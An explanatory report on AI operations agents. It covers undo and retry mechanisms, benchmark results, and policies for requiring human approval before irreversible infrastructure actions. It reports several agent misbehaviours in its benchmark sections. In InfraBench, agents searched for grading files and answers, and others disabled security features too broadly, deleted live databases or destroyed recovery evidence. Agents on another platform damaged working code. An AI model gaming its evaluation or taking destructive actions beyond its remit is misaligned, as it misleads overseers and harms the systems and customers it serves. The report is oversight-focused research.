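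That evening, an official at headquarters asked whether the plant could wait for fresh water for Unit 2, because using seawater would waste the equipment. Yoshida replied that no fresh water was available and that waiting would lose more time.

The preference for fresh water should not be blamed for the meltdowns. TEPCO later estimated that Unit 1's core was already melting on the evening of March 11, and the explosion caused most of the delay in injecting seawater there. Pressure inside Unit 3 was too high for the fire engines until about nine on the morning of March 13, so preparing fresh water probably caused little delay before then. TEPCO also found later that some of the water had leaked into other pipes. The 52 minutes between running out of fresh water and injecting seawater at Unit 3 are still hard to defend, because the reactor was probably beyond saving whichever water the operators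 used.

### Does double-checking reduce errors?

There are few controlled trials of second checks in aviation and nuclear power. The best-known numbers come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the NRC and based largely on expert judgement. The handbook assumes that someone checking routine work against written instructions misses one in ten errors, but a checker working as part of a two-person team misses half of them.

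If an operator makes a mistake once in 100 actions, a mistake gets past the first kind of check once in 1,000 actions and past the second kind once in 200. The handbook's estimates include no added benefit from using more than two checkers.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs, and a trial at an Australian hospital tested whether the second nurse reduces errors. Kruse and colleagues (1992) found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the drugs and 2.12 when two did. That 29% drop amounts to one error avoided for about every 1,160 doses that a second nurse checked. The researchers doubted that the reduction was worth the nurses' time.

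Douglass and colleagues (2018) put 43 pairs of nurses through a simulated emergency with two planted errors. Nurses checking alone noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, and those using a double check noticed it every time. For a dose calculated from the wrong weight, they caught the error 9% and 33% of the time, respectively. The double check helped with both errors, but two-thirds of the pairs using it still missed the dosing error.

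Results from real wards are less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children. When hospital rules required a double check, doses that received one did not have a significantly lower error rate than doses that didn't. Almost none of those checks were independent, because the first nurse usually told the second what to expect. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it. They may have checked more carefully because they had a reason to, but the study was observational, so other differences between the doses could also explain the result.

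Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors in giving medicines. Taken together, this work supports a second check when the checker works out the answer separately and the checks are rare enough to get proper attention, but it gives little support to requiring a second signature on everything.

### What carries over to computing

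A computer system can copy the lift-to-move switch by requiring something for a dangerous command that it doesn't require for a safe one. Asking for a database's full name before deletion would catch an engineer who is working on the wrong server, as GitLab's was in 2017. An AI agent can supply the name as easily as the command, so it needs the same separation of permissions as a deletion lock.

Having a second person confirm an action also works for infrastructure repair, if that person checks the system instead of relying on the first person's summary. Suppose the kitchenware shop's responder wants to fail over because the eastern database seems to be down. Asking a colleague "Which database is failing?" makes the colleague look, whereas "The east is down, shall I fail over?" encourages them to agree without checking. Two AI agents built on the same model and reading the same alert may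 well make the same mistake, so a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Independent verification suits backups, access rights and firewall rules, where a mistake may do no harm for weeks. A colleague opening GitLab's backup folder the next morning would have seen that it was empty, which watching someone run the backup script wouldn't have revealed.

Companies can also decide in advance when responders can act without asking, as Boeing does with its exception for a double engine failure. Knight Capital had no such rule for disconnecting from the market. The shop could let any responder close the checkout immediately if it is charging customers twice. Closing it loses sales, but the responder shouldn't have to phone the owner first, the way Yoshida's superiors had to wait for the government.

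Other features depend on conditions that are rare in computing. Pilots practise a short list of emergencies in simulators, and a 737's fuel levers are in the same place on every flight. The shop's software may change ten times a day, so last month's practice may be for a system that no longer exists. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels marked more than a hundred tools as irreversible, while Boeing's list has only a handful of controls. A reviewer who has to confirm all of those tools, whether beside the responder or through a cloud system's multi-person approval, will probably start to act like the nurses who are told what to expect.

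The second pilot is also already in the next seat, looking at the same engine. The shop's responder may be alone at three in the morning, when finding a competent colleague takes 20 minutes. That delay is acceptable before deleting an old database, but not while a fault is destroying orders.

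## How well do AI agents undo their own repairs?

A responder working alone at night could leave more of the work to an AI agent that reliably undid its own mistakes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to do this for services that run on Kubernetes. It uses four language-model agents to detect failures, diagnose them, make repairs and undo repairs that fail. The detection and diagnosis agents can read the state of the services but not change it.

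### Commit or undo

STRATUS groups its changes into transactions. The repair agent records the current state as a checkpoint, runs at most 20 commands, and then compares the system's severity score with the score at the checkpoint:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service promises + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash scores infinity. A service promise might be to answer 99% of requests within a second. If the score rises, the undo agent reverses every change in the transaction. Otherwise, the repair stays.

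In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, installing a bad software version raises the score from 15 to 30, so the undo agent brings it back to 15. In another, draining a machine raises the score from 12 to 18, but the score falls to 9 once the work has moved elsewhere, so the agent leaves the drain in place.

The AWS planner worked out undo steps by searching a formal model, whereas STRATUS keeps a list of its changes, with the earlier state of each item, and reverses the latest change first. It blocks commands that it identifies as irreversible or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

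A test on a hotel-booking application shows why this helps. The application's databases couldn't start because the storage class, a setting that tells Kubernetes how to create disks, was missing. The repair agent created one but specified a type of disk that the test system didn't have. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change that part of an existing storage class, so the faulty one would have blocked a correct replacement. The undo agent deleted it, and the repair agent solved the problem on a later attempt.

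### The no-regression argument

Chen and colleagues call their rule "transactional no-regression". It guarantees that, between transactions, the severity score is never higher than when the agent started.

Suppose the score starts at 15. Reading logs doesn't change it. A repair stays only if the score is 15 or lower afterwards, and undoing a repair returns it to 15, so the next transaction also starts at 15 or lower. The same reasoning applies to every later transaction.

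For this argument, Chen and colleagues assume that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the checkpoint exactly, and that each transaction has a limited length, which keeps a bad repair from running indefinitely. STRATUS can enforce the one-agent-at-a-time rule among its own agents. Exact undo is much harder, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't achieve it for every change, especially when applications hold their own data or interact with outside systems.

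The proof also assumes that the system changes only when the agent changes it. In practice, traffic may rise or a disk may fill up between the agent's actions. A repair can also do harm after the agent has checked the score, as OpenAI's monitoring program did when cached addresses hid the fault for up to 20 minutes.

The proof covers only the states that other agents see between transactions, so even if every assumption holds, customers still experience the worse states inside a transaction. If an agent tries five bad repairs and each disrupts the kitchenware shop's checkout for two minutes, customers get ten extra minutes of errors even though the agent obeyed the rule.

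The score also omits data loss that triggers no alert. Suppose a jammed message queue sets off two alerts, and the agent clears it by deleting 400 unprocessed orders. The score falls because the alerts stop, so the agent keeps the repair. STRATUS tries to block destructive commands, but Chen and colleagues say its rules may not catch them all.

### With and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud failures. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now far out of date.

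| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 13.5 minutes |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 20.4 minutes |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 1.2 minutes |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, and adding undo solved another six. Chen and colleagues attribute this to failed repairs leaving the system in a worse state, which makes the next repair harder. This is plausible, and the storage class is a good example, but 13 problems is a small test. The 69.2% also came from the most favourable setting for the model's randomness. At four higher settings, STRATUS solved between 33% and 56% of the problems.

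On ITBench, another set of simulated failures, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems with or without undo, and 2 when limited to a single attempt. In eight problems, it restarted the failing programs one by one until the alerts cleared. This worked because of a flaw in the test that made the fault disappear when the affected program restarted. In a real system, restarting a program wouldn't correct a wrong setting, because the program would load the same setting again.

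### Newer models and harmful repairs

Clark and colleagues, who include several of STRATUS's creators, later ran the agent with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on SREGym's 90 problems. It repaired 78.5% of the failures, more than any other agent they tested. They attribute this result to its ability to undo and retry.

Their other results make this less convincing. Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's undo system, repaired 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added brief disturbances unrelated to the failure, such as pausing another program, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code repaired 76.3%. The two agents differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of undo. Still, the large advantage that undo gave GPT-4o may not carry over to models that make fewer bad repairs.

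Retrying can compensate for a wrong diagnosis, but each extra attempt is another change to a running system. Depending on the agent and conditions, repairs succeeded 22% to 62% of the time after an incorrect diagnosis. Without added disturbances, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts in those cases, compared with 1.9 after a correct diagnosis.

Extra attempts also take time. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test in which several faults overlap, describes an agent that correctly identified a faulty service in a simulated shop but made two useless configuration changes and tried a patch that the system rejected. It then rolled back the software only two minutes before the test removed the fault, too late for the rollback to take effect. On a similar fault in another simulated shop, a different agent rolled back within three minutes and the service recovered.

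SREGym's main results don't include a rate of harmful repairs. A repair that changes nothing and one that breaks a second service both count as failures. Fu and colleagues also point out that AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym don't check whether a successful repair lasts or whether the agent changed things it should have left alone.

### Did the last action take effect?

Before an agent can undo or repeat an action, it needs to know whether the action happened. Suppose the shop's agent requests a £5 refund, the payment company pays it, and the network loses the confirmation. If the agent tries again, the customer may get £10, but if the refund had failed and the agent didn't retry, the customer would get nothing.

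*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this problem. It has 36 tasks for simulated business systems, including payments, databases and messaging, with 12 kept for the final test. Each trial ran the same task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with an injected failure. In the main test, the action succeeded but the confirmation never arrived.

Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of normal runs. When a normal run succeeded, they completed the version with a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of normal runs but recovered only 21.5% of the time with simple retries, compared with 42.8% for the small models using the same method.

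UndoBench sits between the agent and the simulated services, where it logs every call, whether the call changed anything, and whether the agent received confirmation. It also checks the final state of each system. An agent that charges a customer twice therefore fails even if it reports success.

The agent can't see that log, but software around it can ask the service before retrying. If the agent was launching a new release, for example, the software looks for that release in the list of running services and skips the second launch if it is there. Sah and colleagues added this method after the main study and tried it with the two commercial models on four multi-step tasks:

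| When the failure occurred | Recovery with simple retries | Recovery when checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action changed anything | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the action | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the action, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 75.0% |

Checking first worked well when a confirmation was lost, but when the failure came partway through, it recovered only the release task. In a storage task, the check couldn't detect a partial upload, so the agent started another. In a Git task, a leftover lock file blocked the next command.

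For seven of the 12 test tasks, the service offered no way to check whether the action had succeeded, so the software did not repeat it. That was always the right choice in the main test, because every action had succeeded. In real use, some actions would fail, and not repeating them would leave the work undone.

The most effective remedy was to give each action a unique key and have services check it so they could ignore repeats, much like Gray's numbered actions. The commercial models' recovery rate was 33.2% when only three of the 12 tasks used services that checked these keys. It rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates, when all 12 did.

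Despite its name, UndoBench mainly measures whether agents avoid repeating an action. Sah and colleagues didn't compare methods that restore a saved state or run compensating actions, and they didn't test failures during compensation. The results suggest how often the shop's agent might pay a refund twice, but not whether it could recover money it had sent to the wrong customer.

### What remains after a successful repair

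In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what agents leave behind. They gave 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as recovering a damaged database or removing a dead server from a cluster. Some tasks used physical machines. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, did everything correctly in 28 of its 36 attempts. Sonnet 4.6, the model behind STRATUS's best SREGym score, came sixteenth.

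| What the checks tested | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Function: the service works again | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| Durability: the repair survives a restart or a reload of the settings | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| Cleanup: no leftover settings, packages or open incident records | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

These percentages come from different mixes of tasks, so they don't show the same repairs failing at successive stages. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks. In one, the agents had to close an incident record and passed 1 of 54 checks. In the other, they passed 188 of 432, or 44%. The overall pass rate of 38.9% is good evidence that agents neglected these cleanup jobs, but a poor estimate of how often they fail to clean up in general.

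A repair that isn't durable can disappear weeks later, like the confirmed firewall rule that nobody copied into the start-up file.

The most worrying result came from diagnosis. In the damaged-database task, the recent changes were in a separate log. Opening the database could make it process the log and discard pages the agent needed to recover the data. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt destroyed evidence this way. An undo list like STRATUS's would probably not have helped, because it records changes, and opening a database to inspect it looks like reading. The agent should have copied the files before opening the database.

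### Why the flagged commands don't give a risk rate

Gao and colleagues also had an AI model review the agents' command logs for dangerous actions. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. In 22, agents were looking for the test's grading files or answers. Two switched off a security feature across a group of machines when only one program needed an exception. The other three destroyed files, for example by deleting live copies of a database or wiping a server to make it rejoin its cluster.

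The shop can't use the rate of three in 16,511, or about one in 5,500, to estimate how likely its agent is to destroy something. The researchers had logs for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, including just one for one combination. They kept the positive findings but not a complete record of what the reviewer had cleared, so an unflagged command may never have been properly reviewed.

The flags also missed known damage. Attempts by 13 combinations destroyed recovery evidence, but only two combinations were flagged for destroying files. The total number of commands is also a poor denominator, because most commands do little harm. Two agents that each delete the same database do the same damage, but the rate is one in 1,000 if the agent ran 999 harmless commands first and one in ten if it ran nine.

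### What the tests leave unmeasured

| Test | What goes wrong | What counts as success | What it shows about undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS on AIOpsLab | A fault in a simulated service | Every service is up afterwards | How many more problems an agent solves with undo |
| SREGym | One or more faults, sometimes with unrelated disturbances | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Little, because the agents differ in other ways |
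| UndoBench | A failure during the agent's own action | The task is complete, with nothing missing or repeated | Whether the agent avoids duplicates |
| InfraBench | A fault, or a system to set up | The service works, and in some tasks the repair lasts and leaves nothing behind | What a repair leaves for someone else to fix |

None of these tests measures how closely an undo restores the earlier state. Chen and colleagues assume perfect undo in their proof, but they don't report how often STRATUS achieved it. The tests have no real customers, so they can't measure how many orders are lost during a failed repair. They also don't cover undos that depend on another company, as when PocketOS had to wait for Railway to restore its database.

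*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) provides some evidence from real use, based on 147 incidents on a platform where AI agents write, test and repair software. The platform could discard an agent's changes to files in its workspace, but an event log outside the workspace kept growing. After the log had collected 21 events over six checks, a test rejected correct code because it counted events from earlier runs.

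In another incident, the platform sent a fault in two components to five agents for repair, and three of them damaged working code. Safeguards also blocked correct work in 12 incidents, and in one of these an agent took 107 turns without getting a change accepted. The study covers one platform, whose builders diagnosed the failures themselves, so it can't show how common such problems are elsewhere.

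The shop could get more relevant evidence by running its agent on a copy of its own system with recorded customer traffic. After each undo, staff would compare the databases with the checkpoint, record by record, and count the requests that failed in the meantime. They should also place some new orders during the repair to see whether the undo erases them.

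## When should an irreversible action need human sign-off?

An agent that does well on a copy of the kitchenware shop will still make mistakes on the real one. The shop loses a few minutes to a mistake the agent can undo, but the only remaining protection against an irreversible one is having a person review the action before it runs. Companies disagree about which actions should require this review.

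### Google's levels and its separate checking service

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy at Google:

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves a repair | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A person | A person | A person |
| L1 | An AI agent | A person | A person |
| L2 | An AI agent | A person | Software |
| L3 | An AI agent | Software, in specific, well-defined situations | Software |
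| L4 | An AI agent | Software | Software, including repairs that take several steps |

A repair agent starts at L2. It moves up for one kind of incident at a time, after its choices have matched those of human experts often enough to be statistically convincing. At L4 it may also try a second repair if the first does nothing, or roll back one that made things worse.

The agent sends each repair request to a separate service called Actus rather than running the repair itself. Actus turns the request into a concrete plan, does a dry run, and checks that the plan addresses an open incident. It also checks for other actions under way. Google's risk assessment covers current software releases, other incidents, the time of day and how much more failure the service can have before it misses its reliability target. If the risk is high or the system is behaving oddly, Actus lowers an L3 request to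 L2 and asks a person to sign off. Engineers can also pause every agent's actions at once with a "Red Button".

These checks assess current risk. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't list reversibility among the factors, though a risk score could include it. Draining the shop's eastern data centre is far riskier at noon on Saturday than on Tuesday night, but equally easy to reverse. Google's check would distinguish between the two drains, which a reversibility label alone couldn't do.

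A check of current risk has the opposite weakness. It might rate deleting the shop's message queue at 3 a.m., with no other incident open, as low-risk even though nobody could recover the messages. Google limits this danger by giving agents only selected tools and by restricting L3 to situations it has defined in advance.

### What Microsoft's and Amazon's agents may do alone

The operations agents that Microsoft and Amazon sell to other companies have simpler rules. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes three modes for its Azure SRE Agent. In ReadOnly mode the agent only observes, in Review mode it proposes each change and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it makes the change without asking. A new agent can read but not change anything until the company using it grants permission.

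Microsoft's agent can take an action only if both its run mode and its permissions allow it, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*. In Review mode, only administrators can approve an action, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. If the agent lacks a permission, an administrator can let it use theirs for a single operation, after which it goes back to its own identity.

In June 2026, Amazon's DevOps Agent, which AWS now calls AWS Ops Agent in its *Document history*, could open tickets and support cases but had no tools for changing a customer's systems. AWS added those tools on August 25. On December 2, AWS published instructions for repair plans that run one stage at a time and that staff can stop or roll back.

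In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the new abilities in August. An operator must approve each change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that operation only.

| | Azure SRE Agent | Amazon's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can it change things without approval? | Yes, in Autonomous mode | No |
| Who approves? | An administrator | An operator |
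| Can it delete resources? | No, in any mode | No, even with approval |
| What else is off limits? | The store of passwords and keys, and anything with a read-only lock | The limits on permissions, passing a role to another service, and any operation missing from AWS's list |

Both companies require a person who wants something deleted to do it with their own credentials, rather than sign off on the deletion. This is a stronger protection than an approval button, because a tired administrator can't approve the deletion without thinking. It is less convenient when an old backup has filled a disk in the middle of the night.

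Deletions and irreversible actions are different categories. Microsoft groups restarting an application, resizing a machine and granting someone access together as write commands, so Autonomous mode treats them alike. Shortening how long a database keeps its backups only changes a setting, but the older backups may be gone by the next morning.

In Takayama's test, Amazon's list had the opposite problem and blocked a repair that is easy to undo. Takayama broke a demonstration system by removing the firewall rule that let programs reach its database. The agent planned to add a rule but couldn't, because that operation wasn't on the list. In a second test, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, and once Takayama gave it, the agent added the route and restored the connection.

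### What written guidance asks for

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises companies to sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, takes medium-risk actions and notifies an operator, and needs explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. The gateway that handles the agent's requests should enforce these tiers so the agent can't bypass them.

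Another guide from AWS is stricter. It lets agents read freely but calls for one reviewer to approve even low-risk changes. Payments, data deletions and messages to outsiders need stronger controls, such as several reviewers or approval through a separate channel. An agent could turn off a feature flag on its own under the first guide, but would need a person's approval under this one, even at night.

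Cloudscape, a set of design guidelines for software, likewise asks for additional authorization before actions with serious or irreversible consequences, such as deleting resources.

Requiring several people to approve an action, like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, protects mainly against a rogue individual or, in this case, a stolen account. Enough approvers must be available, so the shop might accept any two of four named staff. Even then, the shop should require this only for actions like deleting a backup, which are not urgent.

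The contents of the approval request matter as much as the number of reviewers. AWS's first guide recommends including the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history so far. Microsoft's sample request proposes restarting an application whose memory is 94% full. It notes that there was no recent release and that a restart worked last time, but it doesn't tell the administrator what the restart would erase or how long recovery would take.

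### POLAR's search for a way back

*POLAR*, published in October 2026, tests a way to automate this decision. Before an agent makes a change, the software looks for actions that would reverse it. It uses a hand-written list of how to undo each tool's effects and a record of the system's current state, which it rebuilds at every turn.

Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1:

| What the list records | Score of the step |
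|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates, with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up permanently | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the list-writer's confidence in the entry. The score for a whole sequence is the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a way to undo the action completely.

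Suppose the shop's agent wants to charge a customer £5, and a refund would compensate for a mistake. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the charge goes ahead. If the list-writer had set the loss at 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the charge. If the plan also includes an e-mail to the customer, the score is 0 whatever the refund costs.

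The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, running each of the 18 combinations of model and company 150 times. POLAR raised the average task score in only eight combinations. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two strongest did worse with it.

On the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 of that model's attempts to return delivered goods, because the list classifies returns as having an outside effect. Many of the blocked returns may have been what the customer wanted.

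Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding a way to undo changes. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change when the researchers made it accept only exact inverses. The model they tested still gained 0.087 points, about the same as the 0.080 it gained with the full method. Blocking nearly every change worked about as well perhaps because weak agents make so many wrong bookings.

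These results don't measure how much harm was prevented. The researchers also built a version that asks the user for confirmation instead of blocking, but they report no comparison because its surviving records conflict. POLAR may be more useful for informing reviewers, who could see the proposed way to undo an action and its weakest step before deciding, but nobody has tested this use on infrastructure repairs.

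### A policy for the shop

The shop could combine Google's check of current conditions with the five reversibility classes from Waghmare and Sufi. It also needs a threshold for "many customers", say 5% of those using the site.

| Undo class | Few customers affected | Many customers affected | When waiting does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act | Act | Act |
| R1, restorable | Act, then notify | Act if a check of current conditions passes, otherwise ask one person | Make the same check, act and notify at once |
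| R2, compensable | Act within a pre-approved budget | Ask one person | Act within an emergency budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Ask one person | Ask two people | Ask one person, and limit the damage meanwhile |
| R4, irreversible | Save a copy if possible, then ask one person | Save a copy if possible, then ask two people | Limit the damage with a reversible step, and act alone only under a written exception |

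If restoring the exact original state would take hours, the shop should treat the action as R3. A saved copy may move an action to a row for actions that are easier to undo.

At noon on a Saturday, the policy would work like this:

| Action | Class and reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the discount calculator's flag | R1, every customer at checkout | The calculator is charging people twice and the undo takes a minute. The agent turns it off and notifies the responder. |
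| Drain the eastern data centre | R1, about two-thirds of visitors | The check fails because the west lacks capacity, so the agent asks. On Tuesday night it would drain the servers and notify someone. |
| Fail over to the western database | R3, every customer, and R4 for orders that never reached the west | The agent closes the checkout so that no more orders go astray, and asks one person. |
| Delete a jammed message queue | R4, 400 customers' orders | The agent copies the messages elsewhere and checks the copy before clearing the queue. If copying fails, it leaves the queue alone, closes the checkout and asks two people. |

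The failover is the hardest of the four to approve, because someone has to judge how many orders are missing from the west database. The agent can help by showing the last order number in each database, if it can still read both.

### Severe harm from reversible actions

Cloudflare's killswitch change of December 2025 was quick to reverse but still caused a 25-minute outage. A rule that covered only irreversible actions would have let it through, so the policy considers blast radius separately.

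Sign-off probably would not have prevented that outage, though, because the engineers were following a written procedure and a reviewer would likely have agreed with them. For R1 actions that have a large reach and can be done in stages, gradual release is a better safeguard than a second opinion because it can reveal a bug that nobody predicted.

### Three deletions that are safe only separately

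Suppose the shop has a primary database, a replica and a backup, all up to date. Deleting any one of them is reversible as long as another remains, because staff can use it to rebuild the deleted copy. If each deletion has a fixed label of "reversible", an agent could delete all three without taking an action marked irreversible.

Each action needs to be classified again before it runs, because earlier steps can change its class. If an agent deletes the only three copies of some data one at a time, no other copy exists by the third deletion, so that deletion is R4. The check also has to account for steps that are planned but not yet taken. POLAR checks a proposed sequence against the current state and doesn't fully simulate what each step would change, so if the agent proposed all three deletions together, each could appear to have a surviving copy.

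HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes rules that apply to a whole session in AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. These rules can block a purchase that would push the agent's total spending over a limit, even if the purchase is below the limit for a single purchase. They can also require steps to happen in a fixed order. The shop could use a spending rule to limit total refunds, since 300 separate £5 refunds come to £1,500, and an ordering rule to require a tested backup before any deletion.

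These rules work only within one session. If one agent deletes the replica on Monday and another deletes the backup on Thursday, the software needs a shared record of both.

### When waiting destroys data

AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* treats the burden of a human check as trivial compared with the harm from a wrong irreversible action. This is usually true of a planned deletion, but during an outage the delay can do serious harm.

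Approval is worth waiting for, on average, if

*c* × *p* × *L* > *r* × *t*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *c* is the share of such mistakes that the reviewer catches, *r* is the loss per minute of waiting and *t* is the number of minutes until somebody answers.

The jammed queue holds 400 orders worth £60 each, or £24,000 in all. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, asking for approval saves an average of £3,600. Finding a reviewer takes 20 minutes. If the shop loses £100 a minute, waiting costs £2,000 and the agent should ask. At £300 a minute, waiting costs £6,000, and by this calculation the agent should go ahead.

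It is better to reduce *L*. Copying the messages removes most of the loss from a wrong deletion, and costs £300 if it takes one minute. The agent can also take reversible steps immediately to limit the damage, such as pausing a faulty script that is overwriting 20 customers' addresses a minute. A person can then decide what to do about the script's output.

Emergencies in which nobody can save a copy or pause the damage need written exceptions, like Boeing's for a double engine failure. The shop shouldn't let the agent estimate *p* during the incident, because an agent that is too confident in its diagnosis would skip the approvals it most needs.

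AWS's guidance on tiers also warns against approval requests with no time limit, which leave an agent stuck when the reviewer is asleep. It suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. An agent should never treat the lack of a reply as approval for an R4 action. The safe default is usually to leave the data alone and keep the damage from spreading, even if that means closing the checkout.

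### Wrong labels and tired reviewers

All of this depends on labels that may be wrong. Nearly all of Waghmare and Sufi's draft "restorable" labels seemed wrong when Sufi reviewed them. POLAR's researchers acknowledge that the software may approve an irreversible action if their list doesn't record it as irreversible.

Nobody should label an action R1 until they have tried undoing it. The team also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the labels. For example, if the agent's account has no permission to delete backups, the agent can't delete them even if that action is mislabeled.

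People who approve dozens of harmless requests a night stop reading them, so asking a person about every change is a poor alternative to relying on labels. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the same of engineers who try to review every line of AI-written code, and want people to review designs and policies instead. Waghmare and Sufi found in their replay that class-based rules don't automatically reduce the number of requests.

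Asking for sign-off less often can prevent more damage, even with imperfect labels. Suppose the shop's agent would make ten irrecoverable mistakes a year. If it asks about every action, its reviewer gets tired and catches only three of the ten (30%). If it asks only about actions labelled R3 or R4, the reviewer has time to look properly and catches 75% of the mistakes among them. If eight of the ten mistakes have those labels, the reviewer catches six. With these invented rates, the narrower policy catches more mistakes as long as more than four of the ten are labelled R3 or R4 (0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4).

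Companies can cut the number of requests further with standing approvals, which let the agent repeat a routine operation after someone has approved it once. AWS's stricter guide calls them useful for genuinely routine work. But they can go out of date. If the shop approves restarts of its web servers in March, and by November the servers hold customers' baskets in memory, each restart loses data under an approval nobody has reconsidered. Standing approvals should expire, and the agent should stop using one when the action's class changes.

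AWS is also trying to replace some reviews with proofs. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports on Greenlight, a service AWS released as a preview on December 1. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to verify that the agents can't break them. This could remove many routine sign-off requests, since reviewers don't need to check for actions an agent can't take.

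But a proof covers only the rules that someone thought to write. If the shop lets its agent delete any database that has had no queries for three weeks, Greenlight might prove that the agent will always follow that rule. The agent could still delete the wedding-list database that the tax report needs without breaking it. A person would have to find out whether anyone still uses the data, and would need enough time to do so.
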